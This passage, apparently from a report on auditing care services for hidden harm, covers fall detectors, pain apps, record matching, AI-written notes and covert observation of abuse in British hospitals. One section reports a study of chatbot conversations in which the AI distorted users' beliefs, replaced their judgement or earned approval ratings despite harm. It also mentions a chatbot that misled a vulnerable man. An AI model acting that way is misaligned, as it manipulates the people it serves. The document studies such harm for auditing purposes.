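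The outcome data should also come from a source other than the AI system. A fall detector may double the number of recorded falls by picking up falls that previously went unrecorded, and a note-writing tool may record more sores because its notes are longer. Hospital admissions are less affected by such changes in recording. The analyst should then repeat the comparison for people who have no family or cannot speak, since a small average effect can hide a large one in a small group.

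### Overrides and patterns of use

AI systems also produce indicators, such as how often staff override their output. A low rate may mean that the tool is usually right, that staff approve its output without reading it, or that, as in Australia, the rules do not let them override it.

Comparing override rates across groups and reviewers is more informative than looking at the overall rate. If staff override 2% of all decisions but 10% of those about deaf people, the tool probably handles deafness badly. If one reviewer overrides 8% of decisions and another overrides none in similar cases, the second reviewer's work is worth checking. Managers should not reward low override rates, because that would soon make the rates as unreliable an indicator as the schizophrenia diagnoses.

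When a tool sets hours of care, the deployer can follow the people whose hours fell and check their weight and hospital admissions over the next six months. People whose hours barely changed make a useful comparison, though they may have been healthier to begin with.

For conversational products, the developer's logs record when and for how long each person talks. These records are best compared with the same person's past use. If a woman who usually chats for 20 minutes after lunch starts talking for three hours at night, she may be lonely, in pain or increasingly confused. If she stops altogether, she may be in hospital or may simply have lost interest. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart of daily minutes could pick up a gradual rise, but it would not have helped much with Thongbue Wongbandue, whose whole exchange with the chatbot came to about a thousand words. A good indicator should also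 not depend on a party with a stake in the result, and the developer holds the data and may profit from longer use.

### When the detector itself fails

Some AI systems are designed to detect harm or distress. PainChek, a phone and tablet app, scans a person's face for three seconds and looks for nine facial signs of pain. The user then enters 33 other signs by hand, covering voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each sign present adds one point, and a total of 6 or less counts as no pain.

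Sampson and colleagues concluded that PainChek was valid and reliable in their hospital patients. Its scores correlated with those of PAINAD at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. But two scales can correlate well and still disagree about who is in pain, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too low correlates perfectly with the true temperature but misses most fevers. At rest, 86% of PainChek assessments found no pain, although 40% of patients reached the PAINAD cut-off. Even if every PainChek assessment that did find pain was of one of those patients, it would have identified only about 36% of them. PAINAD may be wrong, since other distress can raise its scores, but a ward that switched from PAINAD to PainChek would record much less pain.

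Agreement between users is also less reassuring than it looks. Two people who assessed the same patient at rest chose the same category, from none to severe, 78% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because nearly all of the ratings were "none". Cohen's kappa was therefore only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. Another agreement statistic, designed for such lopsided ratings, was 0.76. Because so few patients were rated as having pain, the study provides little evidence about how well users agree when pain is present.

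The app's design also shows how a fault could go unnoticed. Suppose a patient has five signs entered by hand and three detected in the face, for a total of 8, or mild pain. If poor lighting or a software update makes the scan miss all three facial signs, the total is 5, and the record shows no pain and no sign of an error. A deployer could watch for this by plotting the average facial score separately each week, since a sudden drop on every ward is unlikely to mean that all the patients feel better.

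Fall detectors can also look better in development than in use. Developers often test them on falls staged by healthy volunteers, who drop onto a mat, whereas a frail person may slide slowly from a chair. Frequent false alarms are another problem, because tired staff might begin to ignore the detector or turn it down. If a detector gives one false alarm per resident every ten days, a home with 40 residents gets 28 a week. If the home also has three real falls a week and the detector catches all of them, only about 10% of its alarms are real (its positive predictive value).

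When a fall detector stops working, the lack of alarms looks the same as a period without falls. In a home that normally gets three genuine fall alarms a week, the chance of a week with none is about 5%, so a silent week is a reason to check the system. For one resident who falls twice a year, it takes 18 months without an alarm to give the same reason for suspicion. A pendant in a drawer or a camera facing the wall could easily go unnoticed for that long. Many devices send a regular signal to confirm that they are switched on, but a device can send this signal even if it can no longer recognise a fall.

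Staff can get some idea of how many falls a detector misses by recording each time they find someone on the floor when no alarm went off. If they find four people this way in a month when the detector caught 12 falls, its sensitivity is at most 12 out of 16, or 75%. The true figure is lower if the detector also missed falls where the resident got up, alone or with another resident's help, before staff came.

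## Auditing records and conversation logs

A record audit is a systematic search of existing records for harm that nobody reported. If a care home resident falls, breaks her hip and goes to hospital, the hospital will charge for treating her whether or not the home reports the fall. An auditor who can see both sets of records can check whether the home reported it.

### Matching hospital claims to nursing homes' assessments

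Chen and Grabowski used this approach to find unreported antipsychotics, and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has applied it to falls. American nursing homes must assess each resident on a standard form at regular intervals and when the resident leaves for hospital. The form includes the number of falls with major injury since the last assessment. The government uses these counts to calculate each home's fall rate, which it publishes for families choosing a home.

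The analysis in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) had four steps:

1. Search a year of Medicare hospital claims, from July 2022 to June 2023, for admissions with codes that indicate a fall.
2. Keep those with a major injury, meaning a fracture, a dislocated joint, a closed head injury with altered consciousness, or a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull).
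3. Look for a nursing home discharge assessment dated within a day of the admission, which suggests that the person was living in the home at the time.
4. Check whether that assessment records a fall with major injury.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) found 42,236 falls with injuries that put residents in hospital. The homes had left 18,369 of them (43%) out of their assessments. The report also cites an earlier study of people who receive health care at home, which found that 55% of such falls were missing. The homes and agencies were required to report these falls, so it would be surprising if less visible harm were reported more often.

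The share of unreported falls varied between homes and residents:

| | Higher share unreported | Lower share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | For-profit: 45% | Government: 33% |
| Location | Not rural: 48% | Rural: 31% |
| Length of stay | Up to 100 days: 54% | Over 100 days: 27% |
| Age | Under 65: 55% | 85 and over: 38% |
| Sex | Men: 48% | Women: 41% |
| Home's published fall rate | 0–2%: almost two-thirds | 5% or more: about a third |

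The differences between states were even larger, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who relies on published rates. Suppose two homes each have 200 residents, of whom 12 have a serious fall in a year. If one home reports all 12 and the other reports four, their published rates will be 6% and 2%, and families will prefer the home that hid eight of its falls. One real home in New York reported only three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five stars.

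The inspector general did not establish why nursing homes left falls out. Some may have done it to protect their ratings. Staff may also complete the form before they know how bad an injury is, although they are supposed to correct it later. The matching rule may explain part of the high figure for short stays, because it could count a fall that happened the evening after a resident went home as one the nursing home failed to report.

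*OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, the law firm AGG's summary of the inspector general's findings, states that 63% of the residents who fell were cognitively impaired. The inspector general compared reporting by age, sex, insurance and length of stay, but not by cognitive impairment, so we don't know whether homes are more likely to leave out the falls of people who cannot describe them. This comparison would be easy to add because the assessments already cover mental status.

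Matching also depends on someone sending the resident to hospital. If staff put a woman with a broken hip back to bed and nobody calls a doctor, there is no claim to match. Even so, using claims is clearly better than relying on the homes' reports alone, and in November 2025 the Medicare agency published new specifications for the fall measure that use both sources.

A deployer could use the same method to test a fall detector. For each resident admitted to hospital after a fall, an auditor would check the detector's log for an alarm around the time of the fall. If 40 residents went to hospital and the log shows alarms for 28 of them, the detector's sensitivity to serious falls is 70%. For the other 12, the auditor would check whether the device was switched on. This would find some of the falls that staff never connected with the detector. The log has to come from the device itself, not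 from a summary the supplier has edited.

### Trigger tools

Matching needs a second organisation's records, but a trigger tool can work with one set. The tool is a list of clues that reviewers look for in health records to find possible harm. For example, an order for vitamin K may mean that a patient on a blood thinner has started to bleed. A reviewer who finds the order reads the surrounding notes and test results to judge whether the patient came to harm. The order alone doesn't establish this, since the doctor may have prescribed vitamin K as a precaution.

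The largest relevant study is *Adverse Events in Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2014), by the HHS Office of Inspector General. It covered a random sample of 653 Medicare patients who had gone from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for 35 days or less. Five nurses screened the records with a trigger tool built for the study and flagged 262 patients. Five doctors then divided up the flagged records and decided whether care had caused harm, how serious the harm was and whether better care could have prevented it. They discussed difficult cases in weekly calls.

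The inspector general estimated from their findings that 22% of patients suffered an adverse event, defined here as harm that at least prolonged their stay or sent them to hospital. Another 11% suffered only temporary harm. The doctors judged 59% of all these events preventable. About 1.5% of patients suffered an event that contributed to their death.

The doctors also read 100 randomly chosen records that the nurses had not flagged, and found harm in seven. At that rate, the nurses missed about 27 harmed patients among the 391 they did not flag. The overall estimates imply that about 211 of the 653 patients came to harm, so the screening found about 184 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. Because the check covered only 100 records, the true sensitivity could be from about 77% to 94%. About 70% of the flagged patients had come to harm, which is a high positive predictive value for a screening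 method, partly because harm was so common.

These figures compare nurses with doctors who read the same records, so neither group could detect harm that nobody wrote down. The inspector general accepted that the study had probably missed some events and thought incomplete records were the most likely reason. The study also counted only harm that needed some treatment or intervention, mostly drug reactions, infections, falls and pressure sores. It would not normally include a resident whom staff had shouted at or left unwashed.

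The patients also stayed in the facility for only about 15 days on average, so the rates do not apply to people who live in a nursing home for years. *IHI Skilled Nursing Facility Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Adler, Moore and Federico, 2015) sets out the steps for facilities that want to run their own reviews.

#### Harm that hospitals did not capture

After finding harm in the records, reviewers can check whether the organisation already knew about it. The inspector general did this for 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of such events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

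Staff knew about many of the missed events. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not think 46% of the missed events counted as harm. The official summary, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes this largely to narrow definitions of harm. Norwegian nursing staff gave a similar reason for not reporting missed showers. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

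In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals' incident reports missed 86% of harm events, but the newer figure also counts events that hospitals found in other ways. Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at searching their own records without staff becoming more willing to file reports.

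### When AI writes the record

A record audit finds only what someone wrote down. Researchers who studied aggression between residents in New York nursing homes therefore used chart review alongside interviews and observation. When AI writes the records, it can make this problem worse by removing the clues an auditor would look for.

Suppose a carer records a visit and mentions that a woman left her lunch again and winced when he lifted her. The software's note records only that the carer offered lunch and helped her to move. The note is accurate, but a reviewer searching it for signs of poor eating or pain will find none. If the organisation then deletes the recording, no later audit can recover the missing details.

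AI can also make two records less independent than they look. If a care home and a hospital each independently leave out 30% of injuries, only 9% will be missing from both records. But if the hospital's software copies the patient's history from the home's AI summary, an injury missing from the home's record is likely to be missing from the hospital's too, and the share missing from both could approach 30%. Auditors may find it increasingly hard to avoid AI-written records. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the British charity CARE, says that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one platform.

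The best protection is to keep separate copies of the recording or transcript, the AI's draft, and the version the carer signed. Comparing the draft with the signed version shows what staff corrected, but an auditor has to check the recording to find what they missed.

### Changing one detail and comparing the summaries

Rickman's study of gender bias shows how to audit an AI system without knowing what a correct summary would say. An auditor changes one detail in a record that should not matter, runs both versions through the system and compares the results. The method is based on counterfactual fairness, which defines a system as fair if changing only the person's gender in the record does not change the probability of any output.

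Rickman selected descriptions of people's needs, each between 200 and 500 words long, from the records of 3,046 older people. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then produced a version of each text with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries.

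The comparison covered the tone of the summaries, how often they mentioned topics such as physical health, and how often they used individual words. Rickman also tested the tools for measuring tone and rejected one that scored the original texts differently when only the gender had changed. Without this check, the tool's bias could have looked like bias in the summaries.

Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma's summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* describes two summaries about an 84-year-old. The one about a man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the one about a woman called her "independent" despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the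 second summary might well approve less help. But Rickman's study compared only the wording of the summaries, so it does not show how much care anyone would have lost.

Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about hidden harm. Rickman reasonably left out texts that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender would change the situation, but this means the study cannot show whether models play down abuse. Llama 3 also rewrote every text before any model summarised it. Its clean result may be genuine, but it had the advantage of summarising text it had already rewritten.

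A deployer could adapt the method for people who are often not believed. The detail to change would be who reported a symptom. In one version of a note, a resident with dementia says that her hip hurts, and in the other her daughter says it. The pain should appear in the summary either way. Suppose an auditor tests 200 such notes:

| Pain appears in | Notes |
|---|---|
| Both summaries | 150 |
| Neither summary | 20 |
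| Only the summary of the daughter's report | 24 |
| Only the summary of the resident's report | 6 |

Only the 30 notes where the summaries differ matter for the comparison. If the source of the report made no difference, these notes should split about evenly. A split of 24 to 6 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. The auditor should also run identical notes through the model twice, since a language model can produce different summaries of the same text.

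The method does not work for details that change a person's needs. If the auditor changes a note to say that a man cannot speak, the summary should change. The method also cannot detect errors that affect everyone. For 20 notes in the example, the software left the pain out of both summaries, and a count of differences would miss this.

### Checking an AI note against a recording

An auditor needs to know what happened in the visit to find errors that affect everyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews about AI transcription, held from spring to autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026), cannot provide an error rate. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers' views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight.

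Interviews may also understate the problem, because people who could be blamed for an error have a reason not to look for it or mention it. Social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-written notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

A direct comparison with recordings could work as follows:

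1. Choose visits at random, and include extra visits to people whose speech is hard to understand.
2. Ask two people to listen to each recording without seeing the AI's note. Each lists the facts that matter for care, such as pain, falls, uneaten meals, injuries and requests for help. They then settle any differences.
3. Compare the agreed list with the note, and mark each fact as correct, altered or missing.
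4. Go through the note in the other direction and mark any statement with no basis in the recording.
5. Ask a care professional which errors could have changed the person's care.
6. Repeat the comparison with the note that the carer signed.

The listeners must not see the note first, because someone who starts from it will check whether each sentence is true and may never notice what the note leaves out.

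Suppose the listeners find 600 important facts in 100 visits. The notes record 540 correctly, alter 12 (2%) and omit 48 (8%), so a check for false statements alone would miss most of the errors. If five of the 100 notes contain an error that could have changed someone's care, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. Even if the auditors found no such errors in 100 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 notes a month for a council that records 1,000 visits a month.

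The auditors should also test notes that staff wrote without AI, since tired staff forget things too. Rickman cites research in which language models summarised healthcare records better than people did. A tool that omits 8% of important facts may be an improvement if staff used to omit 15%, though its errors could still affect some people more than others.

A recording also misses parts of a visit, such as a bruise, a grimace or the smell of an unchanged pad. If a resident cannot speak, it contains only what others said about her or to her. An AI note could reproduce the recording perfectly and still leave out her condition. For these visits, someone in the room would have to independently write down what they saw.

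### What conversation logs show

Conversational products create a record as people use them, and the developer can search it on a scale no care home could match. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study looked for signs that the AI in a conversation might disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

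A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Models then summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats. People may still object to this use of their conversations.

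Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severe vulnerability. There were also signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted in ways that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message written by the AI and regretting it.

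These rates are rough. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a model that confused "moderate" with "severe" would still meet that standard. Small errors also matter more when harm is rare. The rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false positives. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise.

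#### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users' actions or moral judgements had been distorted, probably because these users often expressed regret.

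A satisfaction score therefore depends on whether the user has noticed the harm. Most users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so they had no reason to complain. Thongbue Wongbandue might well have given his chatbot a good rating on the day he packed to go and meet it. Training a chatbot to earn better ratings could make this kind of harm more common. The study's test of this was mildly reassuring, because the share of disempowering responses hardly changed when the researchers selected responses using a standard model of user preferences.

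The people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the kinds of people who leave them can change. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the AI had changed, users had become more willing to talk about personal problems, or more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings. A deployer would do better to examine a random sample of all conversations, rated or not.

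#### Whether logs reveal impairment

The study's vulnerability rating covers acute distress, isolation and life crises as well as impaired judgement, so the figure of one in 300 is not an estimate of how many users have dementia or an intellectual disability. An articulate person going through a divorce might score high, and someone with dementia might score low if they chat cheerfully about the garden.

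Some users say that they are impaired, as Wongbandue did, and a simple search for such statements could have found his conversation. Others may repeat a question within minutes, lose track of the date or struggle to find words. But voice software can remove hesitations from a transcript, and poor spelling may only mean that the user is writing in a second language. If a carer types for the person, the log mostly reflects the carer's writing ability.

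Any automatic test for impairment would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a product's users have dementia, and a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 800 people with dementia and 4,950 without it, so only about 14% of the flags would be right. That may be accurate enough for choosing which conversations to review, but not for restricting what a particular user can do. People with mild impairment already resent it when an app restricts them.

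A care provider often doesn't have to guess which of its clients have a diagnosis, because it has that information already. If those clients or their representatives agree, the developer could examine their conversations separately. The sample would be much smaller but far more relevant.

### Harm that shows only in a user's history

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, which they describe as an important limitation. The same overall rate could reflect very different distributions of harm among users. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If the severe conversations are spread randomly across users, about 20% of users will have at least one a year. If they all involve users for whom one conversation in ten is severe, fewer than 1% of users are affected, but each has about 30 a year. The first pattern suggests occasional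 mistakes by the AI, while the second suggests a small group of people in serious trouble.

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that auditors cannot find some harms by examining single conversations. Many products now adapt to what a user has said before, so two people can get different answers to the same question. An auditor who tests an account with no history is testing a system that no regular user encounters. This is a position paper and does not measure how common such harm is, but the reasoning is sound for any product that retains information about its users.

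A companion app might agree every afternoon with a lonely woman that her daughter is probably too busy to talk. Each conversation is kind, and a reviewer would judge it harmless or nearly so, but after two months she has stopped phoning her daughter. To detect this, an auditor should sample users instead of conversations and read each person's history in order, looking for changes in whom they mention, what they plan and how often they defer to the AI. This works only if the developer keeps the logs long enough. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study older ones.

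Cha's diagnosis applies to care-dependent people better than the proposals do. Cha concentrates on harm that users can identify and report themselves, and calls for better ways to report it while using the system. The woman in the example would report nothing, because she enjoys the conversations and has not noticed the change. A reviewer could find the pattern in her logs, but would still need to ask her daughter whether the calls had stopped.

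## Unannounced observation and testing

Records and logs contain only what a person or device put into them. An observer in the room can notice what they leave out, such as a carer lifting a woman roughly or nobody coming when she calls out. But staff who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, so an observation is more useful the less they know about it.

Unannounced observation removes the time staff would have to prepare for an announced visit, but they still know about the visitor once she arrives. Covert observation also hides from staff that anyone is watching.

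| | What staff know | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The date, often months ahead | Unsafe buildings, missing policies, untrained staff | Anything staff can put right or hide for a day |
| Unannounced | That someone is watching, once the visit starts | Too few staff on a shift, people left in bed | Conduct that staff can stop when a visitor appears |
| Covert | Nothing, if it works | Cruelty and neglect that staff hide from visitors | Whatever happens out of sight of the observer or camera |

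### Trials of surprise visits

The best controlled evidence comes from Danish hospitals, where surprise made almost no difference. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals to an announced or unannounced accreditation survey. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and assumed that the survey would fill the two days before it. The surveyors came on those two days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

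Teams of one nurse and one doctor checked departments against 113 indicators. Departments failed to comply consistently in 4.0% of checks at hospitals visited unannounced and 3.5% at hospitals given notice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer failures in unannounced visits to 2.5 points more. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to double the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and the result rules out a difference that large.

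However, the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the survey date had no formal incentive to prepare. If they did not, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. Ehlers and colleagues considered this possibility but found only rumours to support it. The hospitals also did so well that there were few problems for either kind of survey to find.

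Evidence from nursing homes is thinner. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited Dutch nursing homes without warning and returned later for an announced inspection. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of the care residents received. The order of the visits could have biased the comparison in either direction, since the homes had time to fix problems before the second visit and the inspectors may have known by then where to look.

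Australian evidence is also inconclusive. A pilot study cited by Ehlers and colleagues suggested that more organisations would fail if surveyors came at short notice, but *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods Literature review* concluded that there was too little research to say which method works better.

### How staff behave while someone is watching

American hospitals get no warning of their accreditation surveys, but the surveys may still change the care they are meant to assess. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals. Of those admitted during a survey week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one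 fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

The overall effect is small, and its confidence interval comes close to zero. But when the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the fall in deaths was larger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Infections and other safety measures did not change significantly. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think that doctors and nurses may have been more vigilant during surveys. If so, surveyors see hospitals when they are slightly safer than usual.

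Studies of hand hygiene measure the observer's effect more directly. At a hospital in Taiwan, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compared 38 visible observers with 93 hidden ones, mostly medical students on placement. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.) The students memorised a short code for what they saw and wrote it down later. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. The table gives the share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands when they should have:

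| | Visible observer | Hidden observer |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78% | 55% |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Doctors | 68% | 57% |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% |

Visible observation inflated the figures and also changed which group looked better. Nurses scored 16 points higher than doctors under visible observation, but slightly lower under hidden observation. A manager who relied on the visible observers would have sent the doctors for training but not the nurses. Some of the gap may exist because most of the visible observers were nurses, who may have been lenient with colleagues.

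Electronic soap and gel dispensers avoid that problem because they count every use. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, against 1.48 for those out of sight at the same time. The increase came after the auditor arrived, and use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found that use in the room nearest the auditor rose about 2.5-fold, and that the effect did not last more than an hour after the auditor left. An inspector who spends the morning in a lounge therefore learns little about how staff behave in the bathrooms or in the afternoon.

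American guidance from 2022, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, tells hospitals not to use visible observers to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care. It adds that hidden observation has its own biases, partly because staff sometimes notice the observers.

### Why the trials do not settle the question of abuse

The Danish surveyors checked, for example, how staff identified patients and how quickly they reacted to test results. A hospital cannot fix a poor system for handling test results once a surveyor has arrived, so if it has not prepared for an announced visit, announced and unannounced surveys will both find the fault.

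A carer who taunts a patient can stop as soon as they see a visitor, so surprise does little to expose conduct like this. The trial compared two kinds of visible observation and included no hidden observers. Both kinds could have missed all deliberate abuse and still produced the same result.

People who forget to clean their hands usually have nothing to hide, yet they still behave differently when observed. Someone who hits residents could lose their job or go to prison, so they have a much stronger reason to behave well until the visitor leaves. No trial has measured the size of this effect, and one would be hard to design, but several scandals in British hospitals give some idea of it.

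### Undercover filming at Winterbourne View and Whorlton Hall

In 2011 the BBC programme Panorama sent a reporter with a hidden camera to work at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities and autism. The film showed staff slapping patients, pinning them to the floor and taunting them. A senior nurse had already warned the hospital's managers and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services in England, but the abuse continued. Courts later sentenced 11 members of staff.

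Eight years later, Panorama filmed undercover at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital in County Durham that received public funding to care for similar patients. The footage showed staff threatening and taunting patients, and six staff members joked about times they had deliberately hurt someone, according to The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients*.

CQC inspectors wrote a critical report on Whorlton Hall in 2015, but the regulator did not publish it. BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse* reports that the CQC considered it badly written and thought some findings lacked evidence. CQC's *Whorlton Hall Quality Report* (2016) rated the hospital good and described the staff as kind. Inspectors returned in March 2018 after a whistleblower raised concerns. They found that some staff worked 24-hour shifts and that agency workers lacked training, but the hospital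 kept its rating. The patients they spoke to said they felt safe, according to Teesdale Mercury's *Watchdog apologises for missing sickening abuse of vulnerable people at Whorlton Hall*.

The BBC counted at least 100 visits by official agencies in the year before the abuse came to light. If each visit had independently had a 3% chance of exposing the abuse, the chance that all 100 would fail was just under 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the real chance per visit was probably lower than 3%. The visits were not independent, and many of the visitors were not looking for abuse, but ten more visits of the same kind would still have done little to expose it.

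The CQC asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, to find out why it had missed the abuse. Murphy found that inspectors had followed their procedures (CQC, 2020), so the procedures themselves needed to change. Murphy's second report criticised inspection as too focused on process and poor at recognising closed cultures, according to Mills & Reeve's *CQC inspections and regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2022). In a closed culture, staff are cut off from outsiders and loyal to one another, and bad treatment can come to seem normal.

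One of Murphy's recommendations was to carry out more unannounced inspections, including in the evening and at weekends (HSJ, *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker*). This is sensible because fewer managers and relatives are around at those times. But officials made an unannounced visit to Whorlton Hall in July 2018 to monitor the use of the Mental Health Act and reported no problems, according to CQC (2019). That visit was narrower than a full inspection, so it is only weak evidence against surprise visits.

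The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists other suggestions from the review that deal more directly with concealment: long interviews with patients and families, cameras, and interviews with short-term staff who have left. Former staff no longer depend on the manager for work or have to face their colleagues the next day. Murphy later called for guidelines on when to gather evidence by open or covert surveillance. According to CQC, she also recommended that the regulator never give a good rating to a service that often restrains or isolates people, a rule that would not require an inspector to witness anything.

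Undercover filming cannot show how common abuse is, because journalists go where they have a tip and the hospitals they film are not a random sample. Film that convinces viewers may also not be enough to convict everyone in it. Prosecutors charged nine Whorlton Hall staff, and the jury found four guilty, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes*.

### Camera footage from Muckamore Abbey

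At Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland, covert observation happened by mistake. Almost all the patients had severe learning disabilities or were autistic, and most could not speak. In 2017 Glynn Brown learned that staff might have assaulted his son Aaron. He was told there was no footage because the hospital had never switched on its new cameras. In fact the cameras had been running for six months without the staff's knowledge and had stored 300,000 hours of video, according to the BBC's *'My disabled son was punched'*.

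Descriptions of the footage obtained by the BBC include patients being punched, kicked and dragged across the floor. After an early review, police said they had identified 1,500 crimes on one ward, or about eight a day (Dearden, 2019, *CCTV footage reveals '1,500 crimes against patients' in six months*). These are police allegations, and some of the people charged have pleaded not guilty.

At that rate, if the incidents were spread evenly over 16 waking hours, an inspector who could see the whole ward for six hours would have had a 95% chance of being present for at least one. The real chance would have been lower, because incidents cluster and an inspector sees one room at a time. Even so, if an inspector saw nothing, it is much more likely that staff behaved differently in front of visitors than that the inspector was unlucky.

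The public inquiry into Muckamore Abbey Hospital published its report on 18 June 2026. Its *Chair's Address Introducing the Report* (2026) says that the regulator had spotted several problems at the hospital but never the abuse. Brennan's *Muckamore abuse inquiry finds 'profound and deeply troubling' failures in care* reports that the inquiry called the footage "essential in revealing the truth".

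Relatives had also seen grip marks, black eyes and broken bones, which staff often blamed on self-injury or other patients. Violence on the wards rose from 2011, and managers attributed the increase to better reporting. The hospital dealt with incidents one at a time, and wards handled many complaints themselves, so the trust that ran the hospital missed the pattern.

#### Searching 300,000 hours of video

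Someone who watched video for 1,600 hours a year would need about 190 years to watch all the footage. The trust's reviewers watched samples at up to eight times normal speed, and one called the task impossible. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry found that the trust had managed the review badly and left the reviewers isolated and unsupported, while many of the hospital's staff reviled them. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2024) recorded in notes disclosed to the inquiry that reviewers had spent different amounts of time on the footage and had not watched it in order. Officers were not confident that anyone had viewed all the footage from one ward.

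Random sampling would have quickly shown the hospital had a problem. If reviewers watch a random 2% of the footage and each incident is brief, they should see about 30 of the 1,500 incidents on that ward. But sampling is a poor way to find every victim. Reviewers have a 2% chance of seeing an assault on a patient who was assaulted once, and an 18% chance if the patient was assaulted ten times. They would almost certainly see one if the patient was assaulted 200 times. Brown says he lost count at about 200 incidents involving Aaron.

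Short samples are also bad at revealing neglect. According to the BBC, one patient spent 18 hours in one day locked in a room. A minute of that footage would show a person alone behind a door, which might be harmless. A reviewer has to follow the same patient for hours to recognise the neglect, because only then is it clear that nobody comes.

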